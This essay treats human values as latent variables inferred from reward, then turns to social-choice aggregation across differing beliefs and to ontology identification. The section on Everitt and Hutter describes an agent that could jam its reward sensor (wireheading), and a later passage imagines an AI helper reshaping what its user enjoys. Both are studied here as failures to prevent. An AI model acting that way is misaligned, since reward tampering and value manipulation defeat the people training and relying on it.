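### Reward as evidence

People often talk as if they could be wrong about their values. Someone might say they thought they wanted to be a lawyer but were only following their parents' plan. A skeptic could answer that this person learned about legal work rather than about their values. But people can also misjudge their reactions to things they understand well. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes someone who expects to value power even if getting it does others some harm, then feels far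 more squeamish than expected about harming them.

If people learn about their values, they need evidence, and it is puzzling how any fact could be evidence about what someone should want. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the evidence is reward, meaning the signals by which the brain marks things as good or bad. On their account, the brain uses these signals to update its beliefs about its owner's values, much as it updates any other belief. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, averaging over its uncertainty about values as well as its uncertainty about the world:

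$$\sum_u P(u) \sum_x P(x \mid do(a))\, u(x).$$

It is less clear what these beliefs are about, since no object in the world is Ana's true utility function. Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a strange object in a computer-generated video. The object exists nowhere else, but viewers can notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there later. The object is real in the sense that the pictures are much easier to predict and describe if they all show one object. They argue that values, like Harry Potter, are real in the same sense. A person's values are whatever consistent valuation gives the shortest description of that person's rewards.

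Suppose Ana's brain produces 1,000 signals, each good or bad. If they follow no pattern, recording them takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "good when my friend is doing well" predicts 95 percent of them, recording them takes about 286 bits, plus perhaps 50 to state the rule. This saving makes it correct to say that Ana values her friend's welfare.

The same test separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. If a different rule turns out to fit the whole record better, Ana was wrong about her values. If one rule fits the early signals and another fits the later ones, her values changed. Wentworth and Lorell give aging and pregnancy as examples of bodily changes that can alter a person's values. The person who felt squeamish about power would have felt that way all along, so only their beliefs changed.

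### Learning from reward without chasing it

Wentworth and Lorell point out that their model resembles an earlier design for AI agents. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) wanted to design an agent that people could train with rewards but that would have no incentive to tamper with them. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, $u^*$.

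In their main example, a judge watches a chess game and sends the agent a reward of $u^*(s)$, where $s$ is the state of the world. That state includes the agent's own sensors, so the reward $r$ that arrives may not be the one the judge sent. The agent has beliefs $B$ about what states and rewards to expect, and beliefs $C$ about which utility function is the true one. After receiving $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every utility function that doesn't give $s$ a utility of $r$. The value of an action $a$ is then

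$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s).$$

This doesn't yet solve the problem. Every remaining utility function gives $s$ a utility of exactly $r$, so the average over $u$ is $r$, and the agent maximizes expected reward like an ordinary reinforcement learner.

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to the usual goal, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the opposite goal, under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent could lose on purpose and jam its sensor so that it always reads 1. That reading would rule out the usual goal, and the agent would conclude that losing had been right.

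| Action | Value without a constraint | Allowed under the constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the position neutral, leave the sensor alone | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, leave the sensor alone | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, jam the sensor at 1 | 1 | No |

Everitt and Hutter's constraint allows an action only if, in every state it might lead to, the agent's two sets of beliefs agree about the reward:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

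If the agent loses with a jammed sensor, $B$ gives a reading of 1 a probability of 1, but $C$ gives it only 1/3. For the actions that remain, the value simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s).$$

Reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with it. The agent still learns from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Holding up a picture of milk while looking would be something like jamming the sensor.

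The designer doesn't have to list every form of tampering. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always altered its reward signal to get the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constraint left the new agent only untampered states to choose from. But the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and the designer has to make $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensors are working. Everitt and Hutter also leave ontology identification as an open problem.

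The design also differs from Ana's situation in that the chess agent's $u^*$ belongs to a judge and exists whether or not the agent ever discovers it. Ana has no judge, so Wentworth and Lorell rely on compression to provide something her estimates can be right or wrong about.

### People who embrace the drug

A drug rush is a powerful reward signal, but few people who feel one conclude that their values have changed. Wentworth and Lorell explain this by returning to the video. Viewers know televisions can fail in ways that turn half the screen blue, so when this suddenly happens, they assume the television is faulty, not that half the object has become a blue square. People likewise know that drugs interfere with reward.

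Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she values all-night parties. Her chance of feeling elated at one is 0.8 if she values them and 0.2 if she doesn't. If she goes to one and feels elated, her estimate rises to 0.63. But if she took a drug that makes almost anyone elated almost anywhere, she is about equally likely to feel elated whether or not she values the parties, so her estimate should stay at about 0.3.

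Steven Byrnes, who studies the neuroscience of motivation for its bearing on AI, objected that some people say they love the drug and want more of it. He thinks the brain models its owner as someone whose "wants" are the root causes of what they do. A craving counts as a want if the thought of oneself pursuing the drug feels good, and as an intrusion if that thought feels bad. The thought might feel bad only because other people disapprove, in which case the person's conclusion that the drug is distorting their reward would come from their motivations, not from an impartial inference from evidence. Byrnes also describes someone who takes an allergy pill that makes them drowsy. They resist the drowsiness at first, then give up on their work and decide they want to sleep.

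Wentworth replied that this is mostly compatible with the theory. A person's model of the world includes a model of themselves, so they can assign one value to the drug and another to being someone who pursues it. That explains the mixed feelings, but not which of them are misleading. The biology may not settle this either. People generally trust hunger and distrust amphetamine, yet *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) explains the effects of salt hunger and of amphetamine in the same way, as changes in the brain's current state that make a learned cue more attractive.

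Wentworth also argues that a latent variable can be useful even if no amount of evidence would determine it exactly. His example is the temperature of a gas in a simple statistical model. Someone who knew the speed and direction of every molecule would still be slightly unsure of the temperature, by about 3 percent for 600 molecules. That uncertainty shrinks as the number of molecules grows, whereas two people who have the same rewards but disagree about whether a drug reveals their values or distorts them might never come closer to agreement.

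### The salt-starved rats

Another objection comes from a rat experiment in Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

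One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached it at once, sniffed it and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, even though that much salt had always tasted disgusting to them. When their sodium levels returned to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal.

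One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's essay argued that equating values with reward misdescribes these rats. In the reader's view, the rats valued keeping their bodies in balance all along, so they didn't go from disliking salt to valuing it. Wentworth answered that the better description is whichever one compresses the rewards better. That seems right, though it may not always settle the question. A description with two sets of values has to include each switch between them, while a single rule about the body's sodium doesn't, so the single rule does better the more often an animal runs short of salt. For a rat that runs short once in its life, the two may be about equally good.

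Evidence from other bodily needs supports the single rule. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) notes that food is more rewarding to the hungry, water to the thirsty and warmth to the cold, so one rule about bodily balance can cover many rewards. Salt is still unusual. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of salt lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons in normal conditions and raised it sharply when the rats were short of sodium. The researchers knew of no other food that can change from punishment to reward in this way.

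Compression also doesn't explain how the rats in the experiment came to value salt. They changed their behavior before salt had ever tasted pleasant to them, so they can't have learned its new value from past rewards. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes (2024) argues that one part of the brain learns that the lever means salt is coming, and inborn circuits make that prediction attractive when the body needs salt.

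Rats have to learn some of their wants. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine taught hungry rats to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain only if they had drunk sugar-water while thirsty before. In a related experiment, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. They seemed to want the food from a few steps away but not when they reached it. Rats therefore use reward as some of their evidence, but they also seem to start with built-in assumptions, and they may not combine everything into a single estimate.

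### Values that other people put there

Upbringing can change what a person finds rewarding. One reader imagined a child who grows up among hardworking peers and comes to enjoy doing their duty. With different parents, the same child might have come to enjoy solving puzzles. The reader also described moving to a new town and gradually adopting its politics, without being able to say afterwards whether the change was good. If a misleading argument caused the change, the person can correct the mistake as they would any other false belief, but the child who enjoys duty hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

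Byrnes made a similar point in reply to Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), which distinguishes what people yearn for from what others tell them to value. A 12-year-old may feel real delight in a style of clothing that she copied from celebrities. Wentworth replied that the style is part of her values if it delights her in itself, wherever she got it, but not if she mostly feels anxious or wants to be liked.

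He takes the same view of heroin, which he says can overwrite a person's values. People's current values give them good reason to avoid this, but once it has happened they have no particular reason to undo it. Compression can reconcile this with the earlier claim that a drug rush is only a fault in the signal. In Ana's record, each signal that breaks the 95 percent rule takes about 4.3 bits to record. A second rule would take perhaps 50 bits, plus 20 to specify when it starts and stops. Treating ten strange signals as faults takes about 43 bits, which is less than the 70 for a second rule, but a hundred would take about 430, so treating them as a new value makes the record shorter.

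If an AI helper made Ana enjoy cheerful letters for their own sake, and kept this up for long enough, the theory would, uncomfortably for the helper's designers, count the letters as one of her values. To prevent this, the helper would have to give weight to the values she had before it interfered, as Wentworth recommends for heroin.

### Does human reward compress?

Wentworth and Lorell admit their view is an empirical bet. They say that if no consistent valuation gives a short description of a person's rewards, a skeptic who says there is nothing for people to estimate "would be entirely correct". In November 2025 Wentworth still wrote that nobody really knows what human values are, "or even whether they're A Thing at all". The studies of salt and hunger suggest that many bodily rewards follow fairly simple rules. But rats provide little evidence about whether the rewards people get from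 friendship, work and politics fit together into one valuation.

Reward might also be the wrong place to look for a person's values. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that identifying values with the brain's representations of reward or expected value is incomplete. One of Wentworth's readers firmly values helping sick friends, but feels only annoyance at the thought of driving over with their groceries. Another imagined losing all reward signals and receiving a device that could program new ones. Most people would presumably use it to restore their old reactions, which suggests that they would still have values to guide them. Wentworth compared this to rebuilding a lost database (the reward signals) from a temporary copy (the person's remaining sense of their values), which is useful in an emergency even though the database is normally the authority. This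 is a fair answer if the copy contains only what was once in the database, but if people also revise their values through argument and reflection, some of what they value may never have been in the reward signals.

Byrnes doubts the bet for a more general reason. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), he argues that desires, preferences and values are all built from valence, roughly the brain's running judgment of whether a thought is worth pursuing. He accepts that desires shift as people learn and reflect, but doesn't think they converge on a set of true values.

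### What follows for the friend's happiness

If Wentworth and Lorell are right, Ana can still value her friend's happiness and not just the reward it brings her. Reward would be her evidence about what she values, just as light is her evidence about trees. But the evidence is indirect, because her reward comes when she reads a cheerful letter, not when her friend becomes happy, so "Ana values cheerful letters" and "Ana values her friend's happiness" describe most of her rewards equally well. They predict different reactions when she discovers that a cheerful letter was forged. If her pleasure vanishes, the second description is better.

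A helper would then have to find both the variable in its own model that corresponds to $H$ and the weight that Ana gives it. Her account of that weight would be evidence, but it could be wrong. The helper couldn't check the weight against anything outside her, because on this theory her values, like the widow's ghost, have no referent in the world.

The hidden-variable account can be true even if Wentworth and Lorell are wrong. Ana might have many separate reactions to friends, forests and strangers, with no single valuation behind them, and each could still be a reaction to something she infers rather than observes. The evidence that people care about more than their own experience comes mostly from their choices and judgments, and doesn't depend on how they learned their values. But if Wentworth and Lorell are wrong, there might be no fact about what Ana really wants when her reactions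 conflict, for example over whether to give up a promotion to live near her friend. More evidence about her rewards wouldn't help then, and she would have to decide.

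## How can values be combined across people who believe in different things?

Ana only has to reconcile her own reactions, but a town council, or an AI system that advises one, has to combine the values of many people, some of whom may disagree about what exists. Social choice theory studies how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions. One of its most famous results supports adding up people's utilities, but the proof assumes that those people agree about the probabilities.

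### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955. In the version that Greaves gives in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the members of a fixed group rank lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known probability. A planner ranks the same lotteries on the group's behalf. Everyone's ranking, including the planner's, satisfies the axioms of expected utility. The planner also respects the Pareto principle: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the planner, and if at least one person also finds it strictly better, the planner does too. It follows that the planner ranks lotteries by the expected value of

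$$U_0(x) = \sum_i w_i\, U_i(x),$$

where $U_i(x)$ is person $i$'s utility for outcome $x$ and the weights $w_i$ are positive.

In outline, the proof starts with two lotteries that give every person the same expected utility. The planner must be indifferent between them, so the planner's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. An even chance of $x$ or $y$ gives each person the average of their utilities for $x$ and $y$, and the same is true of the planner. So if one list is the average of two others, the rule that combines utilities must give it the average of their results, and a weighted sum does this.

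The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which depend on how we compare one person's gains with another's. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilities worked out from choices among gambles may not measure how well people's lives go. Greaves replies that "well-being" probably had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one.

Harsanyi's assumptions about the lotteries matter more when people believe in different things. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that his lotteries require everyone to agree on the probabilities. Everyone must also rank the same outcomes, described in enough detail to specify everything anyone cares about. If one resident cares about spirits, the outcomes have to specify how the spirits fare, and residents who have never thought about spirits have to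 rank those outcomes too.

### A shrine that everyone wants

Suppose Ben and Cara are voting on whether their town should build a shrine. Ben thinks there is a 90% chance that spirits exist. He would love to honor them, but if there are none, he would consider the shrine a shameful fraud. Cara thinks there is a 10% chance that spirits exist. She would enjoy the shrine as a quiet garden, but if there are spirits, she would dread attracting them.

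| | Value to Ben | Value to Cara | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirits exist | 10 | −12 | −2 |
| Spirits don't exist | −12 | 10 | −2 |
| Expected value, by each person's own beliefs | 7.8 | 7.8 | 15.6 |

Both vote for the shrine, but their utilities sum to −2 whether or not spirits exist. A planner who adds their utilities using any single probability that spirits exist will therefore reject it.

Giving Ben and Cara different weights doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose a project affects only Ben, and is worth 1 to him if spirits exist and −8 if they don't. His expected value is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$, so he wants the project, and Cara doesn't mind. A planner who gives spirits a probability of 0.8 calculates Ben's expected value as $0.8 - 1.6 = -0.8$, and refuses. Varying the stakes shows that a planner who always respects Ben's wishes about such projects has to use his probability, 0.9.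 To always respect Cara's wishes about projects that affect only her, the planner would have to use 0.1, so no planner can always respect both people's wishes.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved an impossibility theorem in 1979 for methods that combine beliefs and values separately. Philippe Mongin proved another in 1995 using Savage's framework. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) summarizes the result. If the planner must follow the group only when every member strictly prefers one option, the planner adopts one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If the planner must also follow a member whose preference nobody else opposes, no consistent ranking exists. Both results require technical conditions, including enough disagreement among the members.

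Vaguer beliefs don't necessarily make people's values easier to combine. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers people who each have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. If their sets don't overlap, a planner combining their preferences has to give someone zero weight.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin calls agreement like Ben and Cara's "spurious unanimity", because they agree on the shrine only because they disagree about both the facts and the values. He argues that a planner should respect a shared preference because of the reasons behind it, and Ben's and Cara's reasons conflict.

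Gilboa and colleagues give a starker example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to dying, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. Each therefore expects to gain at least $0.85 - 0.75 = 0.10$, but their probabilities can't both be right. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, any two people who assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will be spuriously unanimous about infinitely many choices.

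Differences in taste alone don't cause the problem. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* contrasts the problem cases with a trade between Alice, who would give two bananas for an apple, and Bob, who would give two apples for a banana. Both gain when Alice takes the apples and Bob takes the bananas, and neither has to be mistaken about anything.

Mongin also applies the objection to cases with no uncertainty. In his example, everyone knows that a bridge will both destroy a traditional way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each would accept both to get the one it wants. This example is less convincing than the duel because each group knows exactly what it will get and prefers it to having no bridge, much as in any political compromise.

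Someone could also defend the vote for the shrine, because Ben and Cara are adults and a planner who blocks the shrine denies them both something they want. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the planner's job. A public official who has to justify spending may need better reasons than a vote, but an adviser whom Ben and Cara can dismiss may not be able to refuse them for long.

### Respecting agreement only when beliefs match

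Gilboa and colleagues keep the planner consistent and weaken the Pareto principle. Their version requires the planner to be indifferent between two options only when everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on the probability of every outcome of both. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the planner's utilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and the planner's probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities, with the probability weights adding to 1. The condition doesn't require the planner to approve the shrine. With equal weights, the planner gives spirits a probability of 0.5 and expects −2.

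One problem with averaging beliefs is that the result depends on whether the planner averages before or after learning from evidence. Suppose something happens that has probability 0.9 if spirits exist and 0.1 if they don't. Ben's probability that spirits exist rises to 0.99 and Cara's to 0.5, for an average of 0.74. But a planner who averages first starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 by Bayes' rule. To get 0.9 by averaging afterward, the planner would have to give Ben's new belief a weight of 0.82 and Cara's 0.18, which are the probabilities they had given to what happened.

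Even people with identical beliefs can all be wrong. In an example from Mongin, two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn that contains only a few white ones, then put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Someone who draws a white ball will give a probability of only 0.1 to the total number of white balls drawn being even, since that would require the other person to have drawn white too. If both report 0.1, an observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even, but a planner who averaged their beliefs would still get 0.1. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection to the restricted Pareto principle, and adds that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply it already knows enough to pool their private information.

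Pooling works for the urn because each person has seen something the other hasn't. But Ben and Cara may have seen the same evidence and still disagree. The planner then has to choose how much weight to give each person's beliefs, which the theorem doesn't determine.

### Giving more weight to the better predictor

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) keeps the Pareto principle but gives up fixed weights. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each 20. But if Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed-weight sum of their values can't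 carry out this bet, so at least one of them will expect less than 27.

Critch calls a policy for the machine Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, by their own beliefs. To follow such a policy, the machine has to choose at each step the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\sum_j w_j\; P_j(\text{observations so far})\; E_j[\,U_j \mid \text{observations so far}, a\,].$$

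Here $P_j$ is the probability that person $j$ assigned in advance to the machine's observations, given its actions. The machine judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs and gives more weight to people who predicted its observations better. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

Desai, Critch and Russell derive the rule in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) by adding a hidden variable to the machine's model that determines both whose account of the world is true and whose utility function the machine should pursue. The machine updates its belief about this variable in the ordinary way. Critch admits that the variable is a fiction, but suggests that people who combine several outlooks this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

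With equal starting weights, a machine serving Ben and Cara builds the shrine. If no observation could ever bear on whether spirits exist, the weights stay equal forever. But suppose the machine learns before construction starts that there are no spirits. Ben gave this a probability of 0.1 and Cara 0.9, so those become their weights. The shrine now scores

$$0.1 \times (-12) + 0.9 \times 10 = 7.8,$$

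and the machine still builds it, though Ben now thinks it a fraud. In effect, he has lost a bet. The machine will also favor Cara nine to one in decisions that have nothing to do with spirits, such as where to put a playground. If Ben had been certain that spirits exist, he would have lost all his influence.

This is a harsh penalty for a mistaken belief, and it works only if Ben can't withdraw from the agreement. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that the result also applies to contracts and treaties, where the losing side would have the same reason to withdraw. Critch's proof assumes that people know one another's beliefs and have already taken them into account, but in practice people would have an incentive to misreport their beliefs and values. The proof also doesn't specify the starting weights, so a machine that ignored Cara completely could still be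 Pareto optimal.

### Harsanyi's theorem in Jeffrey's framework

A planner could instead ignore people's preferences about risky choices and respect their agreement only about final outcomes. The economist Peter Hammond has defended this approach. It is hard to apply because few outcomes are really final. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. How much a person wants the swim depends on how likely they think they are to get a cramp and drown. Complete possible worlds might count as final outcomes, but people don't usually have preferences about anything so detailed.

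Broome therefore tests Harsanyi's theorem in Jeffrey's framework, where people value propositions and never have to reach a final outcome. Suppose that everyone's preferences fit the framework, the planner respects the Pareto principle, and each person cares about something that nobody else cares about. With the zero of each scale set at a proposition certain to be true, Broome proves that

$$P_0(A)\,\mathrm{Des}_0(A) = \sum_i e_i\, P_i(A)\,\mathrm{Des}_i(A)$$

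for every proposition $A$, where the subscript 0 stands for the planner and the numbers $e_i$ are positive. If all the probabilities are equal, they cancel, which leaves Harsanyi's weighted sum.

Broome needs two strong assumptions to prove that the probabilities must be equal. One is that each person's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. The other is that for anything one person cares about, something else matters just as much to that person and not at all to anyone else. If Ben dreads nuclear war, for example, there must be something he finds equally bad that no one else cares about. Broome considers this implausible.

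Without either assumption, the theorem can fail. In one of Broome's counterexamples, no rescaling can make two people's probabilities agree, yet a consistent planner can still respect everything they agree on. This small exception to the impossibility results is unlikely to help Ben and Cara, because the two people in the example always agree on whether a prospect is better than a certain benchmark. Broome also suspects that Harsanyi's theorem gets some of its force from requiring people to rank gambles that could never happen, and recommends treating the theorem with caution.

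Broome's own solution is to add up what is good for people instead of what they prefer. In *Weighing goods* (Broome, 1991), he calls the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links individual preferences to the general good. But calculating what is good for Ben under uncertainty requires probabilities, and since he and Cara disagree about them, someone still has to decide whose to use.

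### When one person lacks the concept

Cara has an opinion about spirits, but if her world model didn't include them at all, Broome's version of the theorem would no longer apply, because it requires everyone to value the same propositions and agree about which ones have probability zero. One person can leave out any proposition they consider impossible, but a group can't do this if its members would leave out different ones.

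Economists who study unawareness have begun to work on such groups. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, define unawareness as a lack of conception, not a lack of information. In their example, a builder says that digging near a railway station may or may not turn up an unexploded Second World War bomb. The statement rules nothing out, so it contains no information. But a buyer who had never thought of bombs can now ask how likely one is and what it would cost.

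In their procedure, participants report what each option is worth to them, described in whatever terms they have. A mediator combines the terms and shares them with everyone, and participants can then revise their reports. This repeats until nobody wants to add anything, and then the mediator chooses the option with the highest total value. Payments give people a reason to report honestly. A participant who is the only one to bring everyone up to the final level of awareness also receives a reward, which the others jointly pay for. The planner doesn't need to know all the possibilities in advance and needs to promise only to choose efficiently once participants have revealed them.

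This gets close to Harsanyi's sum without requiring a shared model at the start. It assumes that people can express their values in money and that any two sets of concepts fit into a richer set containing both. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025) notes that the combined set can contain more than any one participant started with. The second assumption is reasonable for bombs and building costs. But Ben may not be able to convey what he means by a spirit, and his concepts and Cara's may not fit together if they divide up the world differently.

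Even if he succeeds, Cara has to decide how likely spirits are, and Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism doesn't settle this. Ben may also have a motive for telling her. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses the objection that people may raise new possibilities strategically, in which case the listener shouldn't automatically take them seriously. If Ben mentions that spirits punish towns without shrines, Cara has good reason to ask why he brought it up. If she ends up giving spirits a probability of 0.1 while he stays at 0.9, pooling their awareness has only brought them back to the original dispute.

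### A road and a hill

Suppose the town wants a new road, and Ben believes with probability 0.9 that a spirit lives in a hill on the direct route. Ben assigns a value of 2 to the shorter journey and −20 to driving out the spirit, which building the road would do if the spirit exists. Cara has no concept of a spirit.

| Option | Ben, by his own model | Ben, counting only travel | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
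| Road through the hill | −16 | 2 | 6 |
| Road around the hill | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| No road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner could translate everyone's values into one model and then add them. Cara's model has no counterpart for the spirit, so a translation into her model might drop it, and then the road through the hill wins by 8 to 4. If the translation instead substitutes Ben's distress at hearing about the road, the planner could satisfy him by keeping the route secret. In Ben's model, the road through the hill scores −10 and the road around it wins. The procedure therefore favors the person whose model the planner uses.

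Counting only the variables that both models share gives the same 8 to 4. This rule favors Cara, even though it looks neutral, because it counts everything in her model but leaves out the most important thing in Ben's. It would also ignore an unexploded bomb in the hill if Ben were the only one who had thought of it.

Ben and Cara could bargain over policies instead of outcomes. They would only have to agree on where the road will go, not on what it would do to a spirit. Critch's framework allows for this, since each person can have a separate set of states as long as they share the machine's actions and observations. However, it assumes that they know each other's beliefs, which is hard to satisfy when Cara can't conceive of what Ben believes in. The result also depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. If no road gets built without a deal, Ben can reject the direct route, and the road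 around the hill benefits both of them. If the town can build through the hill without his consent, he has to offer Cara something worth at least 3 for her to accept the detour.

Finally, the planner could let each person judge by their own model and add up the results. The road around the hill then wins by 4 to −10. This counts Ben's concern without requiring Cara to understand it, but it favors people who believe a great deal is at stake, and it would also approve the shrine.

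Values that involve souls or sacred places can be harder to combine. Suppose Ben and Cara have to decide whether to donate a dead relative's organs, and Ben thinks that the soul needs an intact body. The closest thing to a soul in Cara's model is the mind, which ended at death, so Ben's concern for the soul after death can't be translated into her model. If he thinks the soul's fate is eternal, he may also assign it a value so large that it outweighs everything Cara cares about. A planner could limit this by rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but that would give someone with a trivial preference as much influence as someone with a great deal to lose.

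A sacred hill is an easier case because the hill is in both Ben's and Cara's models. Cara can understand Ben's wish to keep it intact even if she doesn't think it is sacred. But if Ben believes that a nonbeliever defiles the hill by walking on it, a visit that leaves no trace still does harm according to his model and does none according to hers.

| Procedure | Spirit | Soul of the dead | Sacred place |
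|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into one model and add | Whoever's model the planner uses | Whoever's model the planner uses | Both, for visible damage |
| Count only shared variables | Cara | Cara | Cara, though Ben's concern for the hill itself counts |
| Bargain over policies | Whoever needs a deal less | Whoever decides by default, such as the legal next of kin | Whoever controls the land |
| Judge by each person's own model | Ben | Ben, possibly without limit | Ben, including for visits that leave no trace |

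Pooling awareness before using any of these procedures would help with the bomb, because the town can pay for a survey once Cara has heard of it. It would help less with the spirit, because Ben and Cara may not agree on any survey that could find one.

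## What does this account add to ontology identification?

A town planner could combine Ben's and Cara's values more easily if a machine could find, in its own model, what each of them means by a spirit or a hill. This search is called ontology identification. Researchers were working on it before Wentworth wrote about hidden variables, and some of them think he added little.

### Whose concept is it?

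The designer of Arbital's diamond-making machine chooses its goal and can replace it if diamond proves too hard to find in the machine's model. The designer also writes the goal down, so other people can inspect it and chemists can confirm that it describes something real.

Ana's case differs on every point. No designer chose her friend's happiness as an input to her values or can replace it with something more convenient. Nobody can inspect her concept of happiness, and it may not correspond to anything in the world.

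De Blanc's program for translating goals needs both the old model and the new one. A machine that changes its own beliefs can meet this requirement by keeping a copy of its old model. But nobody can give the program a copy of Ana's model, so a helper would first have to infer it from what she says and does.

Still, the difference is smaller than it looks, because diamond is also a variable in the designer's world model, and the designer could be wrong about it. If chemists discovered that diamond was two substances, the designer would have to decide which one the goal was about, much as Ana might have to decide what she means by depression. The designer's main advantage is a fairly precise definition to give the machine.

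### Old problem or new one?

Kosoy's review of Wentworth's essay called the question important but not very novel, and very similar to de Blanc's ontological crisis. De Blanc describes one agent whose model changes and Wentworth describes two agents with different models, but both problems require translating a utility function from one model to another. Kosoy allowed that causal diagrams might be a better tool for this than de Blanc's tables, but thought the essay did little to show it.

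Kosoy mainly criticized the essay for ignoring how people learn. Ana's model is best seen as a prior that she revises as evidence comes in. Her utility function then has to make sense under every hypothesis she might come to believe, and Kosoy's fixed ontology is one way to build such a function. Seeing the model as a prior makes it less puzzling that she can define her values in terms of a model that turns out to be wrong.

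Wentworth's defense is that several failures that look unrelated have a single cause, which is that people's values depend on hidden variables. To test this, suppose that Ana valued only her own observations. Pictures that left out a genocide could no longer mislead an AI about her values, because nothing outside the pictures would matter to her. Her choices couldn't fail to reveal a concern for strangers, because she would have none. And no discovery about the world could show that the things she valued didn't exist. But she might still misjudge a complicated plan, because she would have to predict what it would lead her to observe. Hidden variables therefore explain most, but not all, of the failures on Wentworth's list.

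He also argues that the problem is worse than Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had suggested. Steinhardt pointed out that an AI may represent a person's values as a hidden variable in its own model, and that errors elsewhere in that model could badly distort its estimate of those values. Improving the AI's model would help with that, but it wouldn't help if the errors were in the person's model.

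Kosoy seems right that the translation step is essentially de Blanc's. Wentworth adds the argument that a helper needs this step for nearly everything people care about, even if nobody makes another discovery in physics.

### Five problems under one name

Readers disagreed about what the pointers problem was, so Demski divided it into five problems in a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*. The table shows which of these would remain in two simpler cases.

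| Problem | What someone has to work out | Does it remain if a designer writes the goal "make diamond"? | Does it remain if people value only what they observe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified values | What people would judge best if they could think everything through | No | Partly, since plans are still hard to foresee |
| Compressed pointers | How a short specification can lead an AI to learn people's values | No, the goal is already short | Yes |
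| Identifiability | Which values and beliefs lie behind people's behavior | No, the designer states the goal | Yes |
| Ontology mismatch | How to pursue values defined in terms the AI doesn't use | Yes | Hardly, since the AI only has to locate people's sensory signals |
| Manipulation | How to stop the AI from changing what people want | No, the goal doesn't depend on what people want | Yes |

Demski thinks Wentworth's essay is mainly about ontology mismatch and partly about amplified values. Mismatch is the only one of the five problems that the diamond maker also has, which supports Kosoy's reading. But a complete solution for the diamond maker would still leave Ana's helper with the other four problems.

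Most of those four were already familiar. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns identifiability, while debate and iterated amplification address amplified values. Demski adds that people's actual choices are far too few to determine their utilities, because Savage's theorem needs rankings of impossible acts.

A less familiar idea is the compressed pointer, an AI goal that refers to a person's values without listing them and so can be much simpler than the values themselves. "Help Ana get what she wants" is short, even though a full list of what she wants would be very long. The hard part is turning that sentence into something a training process can measure.

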